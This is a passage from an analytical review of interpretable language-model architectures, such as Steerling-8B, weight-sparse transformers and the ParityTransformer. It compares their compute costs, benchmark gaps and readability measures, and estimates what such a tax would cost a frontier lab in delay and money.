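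Steerling is also a diffusion language model. Training hides a random share of the tokens behind a mask symbol, and the model learns to predict them. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about, before moving to the next block. Guide Labs chose this method partly because the mask gives the model a learned representation of a missing token, which lets people estimate how much each word of a prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask.

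The concept module doesn't need diffusion, and the team also tested it on ordinary next-token models. But if a lab also wants the prompt analysis, any capability lost by switching to diffusion counts toward the interpretability tax. The scaling study leaves out that loss because it compares diffusion models only with other diffusion models.

### What the scaling study measured

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, for a total of four families. The models had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters, not counting embeddings or the module. For each family, they chose four compute budgets, found the best model size at each, and fitted a power law to the four resulting losses. They estimated the floor with a separate fit to all the runs. The table gives 90 percent intervals in brackets.

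| Family | Loss exponent | Floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 (0.058 to 0.062) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 (0.067 to 0.072) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049 to 0.057) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069 to 0.075) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that concepts impose "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty" across three orders of magnitude of compute. But the fitted runs span a much smaller range, a factor of 17 without concepts ($6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations) and 31 with them ($10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$).

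A fixed change in the exponent is also different from a fixed cost. If the power laws hold, the earlier formula makes the compute multiplier proportional to $C^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is $C^{-0.14}$ for next-token models and $C^{-0.26}$ for diffusion. Madsen and colleagues don't give the coefficients needed to calculate the multiplier itself, but the exponents are enough to show how it would change from its value at $10^{20}$ operations:

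| Compute of the ordinary model | Next-token multiplier, relative to $10^{20}$ | Diffusion multiplier, relative to $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| $10^{26}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Taken literally, this would mean that a next-token concept model that needed twice the compute of an ordinary one at $10^{20}$ would need only about a quarter of the ordinary model's compute at $10^{26}$, which is implausibly good. The floors are also implausible, since they imply that concept models could eventually reach losses about 0.7 nats lower than ordinary models can.

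Madsen and colleagues themselves think the concept models' exponents are too steep, and they blame the fixed concept library. Every model has the same 135,000 or so concepts, which are a huge burden for a small model and a light one for a large model. Their formula for counting operations shows how much compute the module adds per token:

| Parameters without the module | Compute per token, relative to no module |
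|---|---|
| 9 million | 2.9× |
| 87 million | 1.5× |
| 401 million | 1.2× |
| 1.5 billion | 1.10× |
| 8 billion (Steerling) | 1.03× |

The smallest concept models therefore do worse than they would with a smaller library, which makes performance appear to improve faster with size. Concepts could also make each training token slightly less useful as models grow, and the module's shrinking overhead might offset that penalty over the range tested. It can't keep offsetting a growing penalty, because the overhead is only 3 percent at 8 billion parameters.

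Steerling's multiplier is about 1.03 in the best case, where concepts don't make training tokens any less useful, but the true figure could be much higher. The low overhead also depends on keeping the concept library small. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. By the same formula, a million labelled concepts would nearly double the compute per token of an 8-billion-parameter model, unless the designers found a way to compress them.

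Steerling provides one check on the extrapolation. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats at Steerling's $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and the actual loss was 2.72. A plain power law predicted 2.25. The fit with a floor was off by only 0.11 nats, but a rough reconstruction of its curve suggests that Steerling should have reached 2.72 with about a third of the compute.

Some of the error may be unrelated to concepts, because Steerling used a different text mixture and masking schedule from the small models. Even an accurate prediction would show only that the loss of concept models is predictable. To measure how much the concepts reduce performance, Guide Labs would need to train an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model without them on the same text, and it has reported no such model.

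### Where the benchmark gap comes from

The team instead compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which it says used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests, while the other models averaged 57.8 percent, a relative gap of about 11 percent. The other models' individual averages ranged from 48.2 percent for Llama 2 to 67.3 percent for OLMo 2. The most useful comparison is with LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and no concept module.

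| Test | Steerling | LLaDA | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 70.3 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.9 | 73.6 | 79.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 45.9 | 54.4 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 64.2 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.4 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 70.3 | 43.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.0 | 31.4 | 16.9 |

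LLaDA is also a diffusion model and averages 61.8, so diffusion alone doesn't explain Steerling's lower score. Steerling matches or beats LLaDA on the first three tests but falls far behind on the other four. Madsen and colleagues offer two other explanations for those four results. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the main training run were mathematics or code. The masking schedule also hid more of the text as training went on, and scores on MMLU and WinoGrande began to fall once about half was hidden.

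Results from a second stage of training support these explanations. This stage used 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and lighter masking. MMLU rose from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4, even though the concept module remained and the model had to rely more on its own concept predictions. Data and masking therefore probably account for much of the gap, but we can't tell how much the concepts contribute without a matching model that lacks them.

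The 11 percent figure also applies only to the base model. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on six tests, which is 26 percent lower in relative terms than the 45.4 percent average for five similar models. LLaDA averaged 54.7 percent.

### How much the model's concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measured readability in four ways. All four improved with compute in the small models, both next-token and diffusion. This is encouraging because larger models could easily have learned to bypass the concepts. The table shows Steerling's results before and after instruction training.

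| Measure | Base model | Instruction model | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting labels | 0.002 | 0.002 | lower |
| Overlap of labelled and unlabelled parts | 1.55 | 2.86 | lower |
| Share of the score from concepts | 0.876 | 0.893 | higher |
| Match between directions and labels, 1 to 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | higher |

The first figure is almost uninformative because it is an average over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight labels per passage in its own test. At that rate, giving every label a probability of 8 in 33,732 would result in an error of about 0.0023.

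The share of 0.876 includes the unlabelled concepts. In the "verdict" example, concepts supply 7.0 of the 8.0 points, or 87.5 percent, but labelled concepts supply only 2.8 points, or 35 percent. Madsen and colleagues don't report how Steerling's share divides between labelled and unlabelled concepts. People would have to name the unlabelled concepts after training, with the same risks as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

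The calculation also ignores signs. If labelled concepts contributed +6, unlabelled ones −5 and the residual +1, the concepts' combined share would be 92 percent, even though the residual provided half of the final score of 2.

The overlap measure is harder to predict than the paper's summary suggests. An extrapolation from compute alone predicted 2.16, so the measured 1.55 looked better than expected. But a second fit predicted 0.62, and it matched the small models more closely by treating model size and training text separately. The overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

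For the fourth measure, a language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words that the concept's direction makes more likely. A score near 4 means that most of the words fit. This is good evidence that the directions have roughly the right meaning, but not that the concepts are active in the right places.

Steering tests cause and effect more directly. The team added a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors as it generated text, and a language model rated the concept's presence and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2. At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength the team tried, and quality fell from 1.11 to 0.97. The team then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. In a shorter trial run, this training barely changed benchmark scores.

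After the second stage of training, the concept score averaged 1.25 and the quality score 1.06. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier model, which is about as good when the two ratings are combined. Steering is still useful when a developer doesn't want to depend on the prompt. But the model needed extra training before it responded well to its own concepts, so the architecture doesn't guarantee control.

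### The layers underneath

The main objection to Steerling is that its concepts appear only at the end. The 32 layers that compute $h$ are an ordinary transformer, with the same dense weights and superposition as any other. If a user asks for 17 times 24, the concept module might show that a concept for arithmetic made the right digits more likely, but not how the model worked out 408. Similarly, if a model planned to deceive someone, the planning would take place in layers that the concept module doesn't explain.

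Madsen and colleagues accept this. They call their interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The guarantee is that the concepts are part of the score's computation and that anyone can calculate in advance what editing a concept will do. The reply is reasonable, but it describes a much narrower achievement than the phrase "inherently interpretable language model" suggests.

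Even within those limits, a label may be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would still be exact, but its name would be misleading. This resembles the way features can pass hidden through SoLU layers, except that here the hidden information would have a label that seems to explain it.

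A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output. It raises a related worry that training the module to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The steering results partly address this, because adding a concept changes what the model writes, but they don't show how much the model relies on that concept when nobody intervenes.

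All the results above come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. The company had raised $9 million by December 2025, according to Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*. In June 2026 it launched a platform built on Steerling. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, called the platform "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". No outside group appears to have published a test of the model. Guide Labs has released it, so others could check whether removing a concept has the effect its label implies, and how much of the score comes from labelled concepts alone.

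### Readable attention and a stricter standard

Steerling leaves attention unexplained. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels per layer in an attempt to make that part of the model readable. Each channel has a learned vector, called a prototype, that determines which tokens write to it and which later tokens read from it. The channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote, with older material given gradually less weight. Tokens with unrelated meanings would blur together in the same average, so training favors giving each channel its own subject.

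The largest models in the Prototype Transformer experiments had 12 layers and a width of 512, or roughly 45 million parameters, and the dataset had 250 million tokens. The Prototype Transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a similar model with ordinary attention, a gap of 0.13 nats. It also trained at a third to half the speed of that model, partly because ordinary attention has much better optimised code. Its computation grows more slowly with the length of the text, but its small models benefited less from longer texts than the other models did.

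A language model rated how clearly each prototype stood for one theme, and the average was 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for features from a sparse autoencoder on the ordinary model and 5.0 for that model's attention heads. The typical prototype still covered nearly four unrelated themes. Some had clear effects, though. For example, disrupting one that responded to female words lowered the probability of "women" by up to 17 percent, with almost no effect on perplexity. Yordanov and colleagues warn people to treat the names they give prototypes as approximations.

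*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes more ambitious claims. It argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and reports that language models built on its theory perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. The Steerling benchmarks don't include a comparison with an equivalent opaque model. However, the result isn't fully independent support for Guide Labs, because Barbiero gave the company feedback on its paper.

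Their theory also sets a standard that Steerling does not meet. A model should use concepts in the same sense as its users, combine them simply enough for a person to follow, and give the same output whenever the concepts are the same. Steerling can fail the last requirement because its residual can change the prediction while every concept stays fixed.

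## The costs and gains compared

Of the seven designs, mixtures of experts had the lowest measured training compute, less than that of an ordinary model with the same loss. Weight-sparse transformers had the highest, at 1,000 times the ordinary model's. In the table, a multiplier of 1 means that a design needs as much training compute as the ordinary model.

| Design | Largest test with a matched baseline | Compute multiplier | Change with size | What becomes readable | How researchers tested it |
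|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | About 1 | None seen from 10 million parameters up | More of the MLP neurons | People judged the passages that activate a neuron |
| Bilinear layers | 500 million | 1.06, or about 1.14 with bilinear attention | Unknown | How an MLP layer combines pairs of inputs | Eigenvectors used to predict features |
| Mixture of experts | Standard: 3.7 billion; MoE-X: 555 million active | Standard: below 1; MoE-X: unmeasured | Standard: saving grows; MoE-X: unknown | Which experts ran; in MoE-X, more neurons | Probing and written labels |
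| KAN | 286 million, with shared curves | About 3.5 in training time; separate curves unmeasured | Unknown | The shape of each curve | Fit to simple formulas |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 | Unknown | Neurons, attention channels and their connections | Circuit size, rules for single weights |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion | About 8, or 14 against a better-sized baseline | May fall, but only two sizes tested | The inputs to each MLP layer | Probing, edits, steering, automated explanation |
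| Concept bottleneck (Steerling) | Up to 5.7 billion, none at 8 billion | Unmeasured, at least 1.03 at 8 billion | Fits suggest a falling cost, but the fixed concept library distorts them | The last step, from concepts to token scores | Match with labels, steering |

These multipliers vary widely in reliability. The SoLU figure comes from a series of models across a wide range of sizes, while the KAN figure comes from one run of each kind of model.

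### Whether a higher cost buys more readability

The designs with the least overhead do little to make models easier to interpret. People rated more SoLU neurons as interpretable, but some features may have moved to activations too small to notice. Bilinear layers can be analyzed with exact algebra, but they don't reduce superposition. Weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much compute as dense ones, and they gave researchers the most complete circuits of the seven designs, down to individual weights.

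Superposition would explain this, since a design that prevents it has to give up the compute it saves.

KANs are an exception, however. They seem to need more compute for the same capability than any design except the two sparse ones, and nobody appears to have used their curves to explain any behaviour of a language model. Part of their overhead comes from slow software, and part of the weight-sparse penalty comes from hardware that handles scattered zeros badly. A compute multiplier therefore combines the capability a model loses by being readable with the inefficiency of running it on today's chips.

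Model size also complicates the comparison. The weight-sparse circuits come from very small models choosing between two tokens in short pieces of Python. Nobody appears to have tried the same tasks and pruning method on a bilinear model or a ParityTransformer of similar ability, so some of the apparent advantage of sparse weights could come from studying models that are easier to analyze. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that no design has yet produced detailed circuits without losing much capability or using much more compute.

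Steerling-8B is at most a limited counterexample. Its concept module splits every score exactly into parts and adds only about 3 percent to the compute per token, but this overhead is low because the module covers so little of the model. Madsen and colleagues report that the module holds 4 percent of the parameters at 8 billion; the rest is an ordinary transformer. They expect the module's share to fall below 1 percent at frontier scale. If it does, the overhead will shrink along with the fraction of the model that people can interpret.

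Parameter count is a crude measure of coverage because every prediction passes through Steerling's concept module, but most of the computation behind a prediction happens before that module. The ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before each of its 24 MLP layers instead of one at the end, and it loses far more capability. A Steerling with a concept module at every layer would be a much better test of whether the pattern holds.

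### Why the readability measures don't convert

We can't rank the designs by how much readability each gains per unit of capability lost, because researchers measured different quantities. These include the number of edges in a circuit (9), the share of a layer's neurons that people can interpret (60 percent), a probing score (0.802) and a concept match rating (3.77 out of 5).

The measures also disagree about which of two models is easier to read:

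- Human raters preferred SoLU neurons to GELU neurons. In the chess comparison, SoLU scored below GELU on both measures.
- An ordinary mixture of experts beat a dense model when researchers scored its neurons on chess, and lost to one when they scored its layer outputs on text.
- The ParityTransformer did better than sparse autoencoders at finding known concepts and worse at automated explanation.

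The first two cases compare different kinds of text and different parts of the models, so they aren't strict contradictions. They do show that the ranking can depend on which measure is used.

A more demanding test is whether someone who has studied the model can predict what it will do on a new kind of input. Gao and colleagues passed it when they used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes. Pearce and colleagues did something similar when they designed an attack on bilinear image models from the weights alone. These results are better evidence of understanding than any average score, but they are individual successes that the researchers chose to pursue, so they don't give a success rate for either design.

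### How well random baselines score

Some readability measures give high scores even when a model has learned little. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge which highlighted tokens actually activated the feature.

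The scores for the trained and random models overlapped at 6.9 billion parameters but were further apart at 70 million, so this measure seems to become less informative as models grow. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

The random models got high scores because their features were simple and therefore easy to describe. One fired on "trainers" and another on "small". Each word enters even a random network as a consistent vector, and the layers preserve some of that structure. In trained models, but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find something real.

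In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead restricted the autoencoder, so that every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Their main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
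|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This baseline is less random than it sounds, because the restricted autoencoder could still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but that still allows a similarity of about 0.6 with an unrelated target direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

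The completely frozen directions are a cleaner test. With them, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so training does matter for both. But the score for finding concepts was 0.70 at one setting, the same as the fully trained autoencoder's. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour would care most about the features that the autoencoders missed.

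Mack and colleagues cite both studies as a reason to build features into the model, where later computation has to use them. That is a good argument for the ParityTransformer's design, but it also weakens the model's 0.016 lead over an SAE at finding concepts, because random directions can do well on that test. The model's advantage in edits is better evidence, because edits test what the features do.

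Anyone could run similar controls on the seven designs. Alves and Vicente did so for KANs and found that most curves fitted simple formulas even before training. Scoring an untrained MoE-X or ParityTransformer would show how much of the trained model's score comes from learning.

### Ordinary models with post-hoc tools

A lab that rejects all of these designs can still apply post-hoc tools to its ordinary model, so a design should be judged by how much more it explains than those tools would. The known advantages are modest. MoWE was only slightly more readable than a dense model with an SAE. The small MoE-X only matched an SAE, and the ParityTransformer's results were mixed. Anthropic dropped SoLU in favour of SAEs. Bilinear layers needed SAEs to supply the features for their main language result, so they are better seen as an aid to post-hoc work than as a substitute for it. Nobody appears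 to have compared KAN curves with an SAE, and Steerling has no matched ordinary model to test an SAE on.

Weight-sparse transformers have the strongest claim to an advantage. Gao and colleagues contrast their circuits with earlier ones built from SAE features, which needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

But ordinary models may contain much smaller circuits than that. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the others were frozen at their average values.

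Earlier studies mostly looked at the output of the MLP layer, where the axes have no special meaning. Using the neurons inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. This required no change to the model and no new training.

Grammar is an easy case, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. The method also freezes neurons at their average values, which can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. But it ranks neurons by estimated effect, which makes accidental circuits less likely than searching for whichever set scores best. If the result extends to harder behaviours, sparse training will have to beat a much better baseline than large SAE circuits.

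#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model reached one particular answer. The usual method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a transcoder for each MLP layer. This is a network that imitates the layer using a few active features at a time.
2. They run a prompt with the transcoders in place of the layers, and add an error term for whatever each transcoder misses. The combined model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
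3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear.
4. They calculate those effects and remove the weak ones, leaving a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer.

The method already works on production models across a range of behaviours, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. None of the altered designs in the table can do this. However, the method freezes attention, so the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular position. Researchers also need a new graph for each prompt, because the average connections between features are noisy.

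The error terms are a more serious problem because they guarantee an exact match however bad the transcoders are, much as Steerling's residual guarantees an exact sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that removing similar error terms from circuits of SAE features severely disrupted the model. The graphs also leave out small effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes keeping only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.

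These tools are easy to get. The open-source platform Neuronpedia (2026) offers a circuit tracer and newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a post on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

They can also require little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each Gemma autoencoder in about 12 hours on one A100 processor. Even at full speed, the processor would do only about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations in that time. Autoencoders for all 26 layers would take at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 1 percent of the compute that Google used to train the model. More thorough tools would need more compute, but they could use many times as much and still stay well below the ParityTransformer's extra 700 percent.

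#### Parameter decomposition

The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers attention as well as MLP layers. It split their 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needed 205. Many of the attention pieces spanned several heads, including a pair that together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Giving the method up to eight times as much room for extra pieces barely changed how many it used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they had.

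The description is far from complete. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as important for each token, or randomly weakening the others, raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 nats to between 2.84 and 3.02. The original model had reached those losses after 8 to 27 percent of its training, so by this measure the readable version performs like a model trained with roughly that share of the compute.

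That shortfall is of the same order as the ParityTransformer's tax of 8, but the two aren't directly comparable because they measure different losses. A ParityTransformer gives users a less capable model, while a decomposition leaves users with the full model but gives researchers an incomplete description of it. If a dangerous behaviour depends on the missing part, the description won't help them find it.

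The percentages probably exaggerate how much is missing. The model had trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, so its loss was falling very slowly by the end, and a small error in the description corresponds to a large share of training. For comparison, an older result found that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE raised the loss to its level after 10 percent of training.

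The pieces also fail when the adversarial test is strong enough. An adversary that took 20 steps to choose which supposedly unimportant pieces to weaken changed the predictions moderately, and one that took 320 steps severely degraded them. Some failure may be unavoidable, since an adversary can combine many tiny effects that never occur together in practice. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. In their announcement, they say that the test still seemed important for finding the right pieces, and that it casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

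Unlike an SAE, this decomposition took a lot of compute for the size of the model. It processed 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original training, but each step ran the model several times and trained a second network larger than the model. A rough count from the published settings suggests that the decomposition took about three times as much compute as training the model. If that ratio held at larger sizes, training and decomposition together would take four times the compute of ordinary training, about half the ParityTransformer's total. The finished model would still run at full speed, and a lab could wait to see whether the model was worth explaining before decomposing it.

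### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The largest models of late 2026 have probably used more, so the gaps below are likely underestimates.

| Test | Training compute | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU, 50 billion parameters | About $10^{23}$, if it used as much text as GPT-3 | 3.7 |
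| Steerling-8B, no matched baseline | $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.8 |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 6.5 |
| Largest ordinary runs in the concept scaling study | $10^{20}$ | 6.7 |
| KAN, 286 million | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 8.3 |

The bilinear and weight-sparse tests were also small, with at most 500 million parameters. So apart from SoLU and standard mixtures of experts, every measured capability penalty comes from models trained with at most a millionth of frontier compute. Across that gap, even a small difference in scaling exponents could change a penalty severalfold.

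Frontier models also differ from these test models in what happens after they learn to predict text. Labs train them with large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks, then use them on very long inputs and as agents that work through many steps. Standard mixtures of experts have been trained and used in all these ways. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of the other designs under large-scale reinforcement learning or in serious agent work, and the evidence on long inputs comes only from small models.

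Interpretations of these models may become less reliable after further training or on longer inputs. The overlap between Steerling's labelled and unlabelled parts nearly doubled after it learned to follow instructions, so later training can make a readable part less distinct. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse model stopped working on long lists, which someone who had studied only short lists could easily have missed. Even for mixtures of experts, the labels may be a poor guide to what an expert does several hours into a programming task, because Herbst and colleagues took them from short passages of text.

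## Could a frontier lab accept the cost

Leading labs race to reach each new capability first, so a compute multiplier matters to them both for the money it costs and for the time they lose to rivals.

### From a multiplier to a delay

Researchers find more efficient ways to train and run models every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ a year. After $t$ years, a design with multiplier $m$ needs $m\,g^{-t}$ times the compute that an ordinary model needs today. A lab with a fixed budget therefore matches today's ordinary model when that product reaches 1, which happens after

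$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-fold cost multiplier would set a lab back about 11 months ($\ln 10/\ln 13 = 2.30/2.56 = 0.90$ years).

Other estimates of $g$ vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold for two sets of mathematics problems, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance. A multiplier of 10 would set a lab back about two years at the slowest of these rates and four months at the fastest.

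All these figures concern the cost of running finished models, while most of the measured taxes concern training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year. At a threefold rate, offsetting a tenfold increase in training compute would take 2.1 years. Their interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

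| Design | Multiplier | Delay at 13-fold a year | Delay at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLP layers | 1.06 | 8 days | 19 days |
| Bilinear MLP layers and attention | 1.14 | 19 days | 6 weeks |
| KAN with shared curves | 3.5 | 6 months | 14 months |
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 | 10 to 12 months | 1.9 to 2.4 years |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.7 years | 4.2 to 6.3 years |

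The delay from using bilinear layers would barely affect a lab, but the ParityTransformer's delay would do much more harm. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so a lab that fell a year behind would be selling a model no more capable than ones its customers could run at home.

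If a mixture of experts gave rival models a sevenfold saving and the ParityTransformer couldn't use one, its multiplier would rise from 8 to 56. At a threefold gain per year, its delay would grow from 1.9 to 3.7 years.

The formula assumes that the multiplier measured in small models holds at the frontier, but nobody knows whether it does. It also assumes that readable designs improve as fast as ordinary ones. Most engineers work on ordinary transformers, and some of their improvements may not transfer to readable designs. If ordinary models improved 3-fold a year and a readable design only 2.5-fold, the multiplier would grow by 20 percent every year.

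Assuming a fixed budget overstates the delay. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. If training compute grew 4-fold a year while efficiency improved 3-fold, their combined growth would be 12-fold, and a multiplier of 10 would again mean a delay of about 11 months. Spending is only a rough guide to training compute, but the delays in the 3-fold column are probably too long for a lab growing this fast.

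The multiplier also describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published losses hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. A readable model with a mediocre pretraining loss might therefore have stayed competitive if reinforcement learning had worked as well on it as on an ordinary model.

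Faster progress shortens the delay without making the readable model any better. A multiplier of 8 delays the lab by 1.9 years if progress is 3-fold a year and by 10 months if it is 13-fold, but in both cases rivals have an 8-fold advantage in effective compute.

### What the tax would cost in money

By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune's report on the company's securities filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), gives revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter. Anthropic therefore had no operating profit to cover the added cost of an interpretable architecture. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

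A single training run accounts for surprisingly little of this spending. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. Grok 4 took an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Assume that an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour. A run of $10^{26}$ operations then costs about $140 million. The tax would change that as follows:

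| Multiplier | Cost of the run | Extra cost, in time at Anthropic's rate of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | $149 million | 2 hours |
| 8 | $1.1 billion | 9 days |
| 100 | $14 billion | 4 months |
| 1,000 | $140 billion | 3.5 years |

So a rich lab could give the ParityTransformer 8 times the compute for one run and avoid much of the delay. But the final run comes after a great many experiments. If each of those also needs 8 times the compute, the increase applies to most of the research budget, and a lab that doesn't expand that budget will run fewer experiments and learn more slowly.

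The lab might also run out of text. Most of the ParityTransformer's multiplier comes from needing 6.7 times as many tokens. If an ordinary model used 15 trillion tokens, its readable counterpart would need about 100 trillion, and the lab may not be able to buy that much good text at any price.

#### Why a tax on running the model is worse

Because an inference tax recurs with every answer, even a small one can soon cost more than a large training tax.

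If half of Anthropic's quarterly $10 billion went to serving users, and a readable model ran 22 percent slower, as the ParityTransformer did in training, serving would cost an extra $1.1 billion a quarter. That would roughly triple the operating loss. An 8-fold training tax on a single run would add about the same amount, but only once. An inference multiplier of 100, the low end for weight-sparse transformers, would raise the serving cost to $500 billion a quarter, about 30 times Anthropic's revenue.

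A company that is already short of processors can't always rent more, so with a slower model it may have to serve fewer customers or set stricter usage limits.

#### Engineering and the risk of a failed run

A new architecture requires engineering work that no multiplier includes. It needs its own kernels, and the shared-curve KANs for images ran over 100 times slower than ordinary models until someone wrote a kernel for them. The lab would also have to retune its training recipe at several model sizes, refit its scaling laws, and adapt its reinforcement learning and serving software, which engineers have optimised for the standard design.

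An unexpected failure would also be most damaging in the largest runs. If a new design has a 10 percent chance of ruining a three-month run, the expected loss is nine days, more than the eight days lost to bilinear layers at a rate of 13-fold a year. For designs with the smallest compute multipliers, the risk may therefore matter more than the multiplier, and a lab would want to see the design work in a fairly large model before using it in a flagship.

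### What the labs have said and done

No frontier lab appears to have named a multiplier it would accept. PIRAMID's goal of staying below 10 is the closest thing to a stated limit, but PIRAMID is a research group and doesn't have to sell a frontier model.

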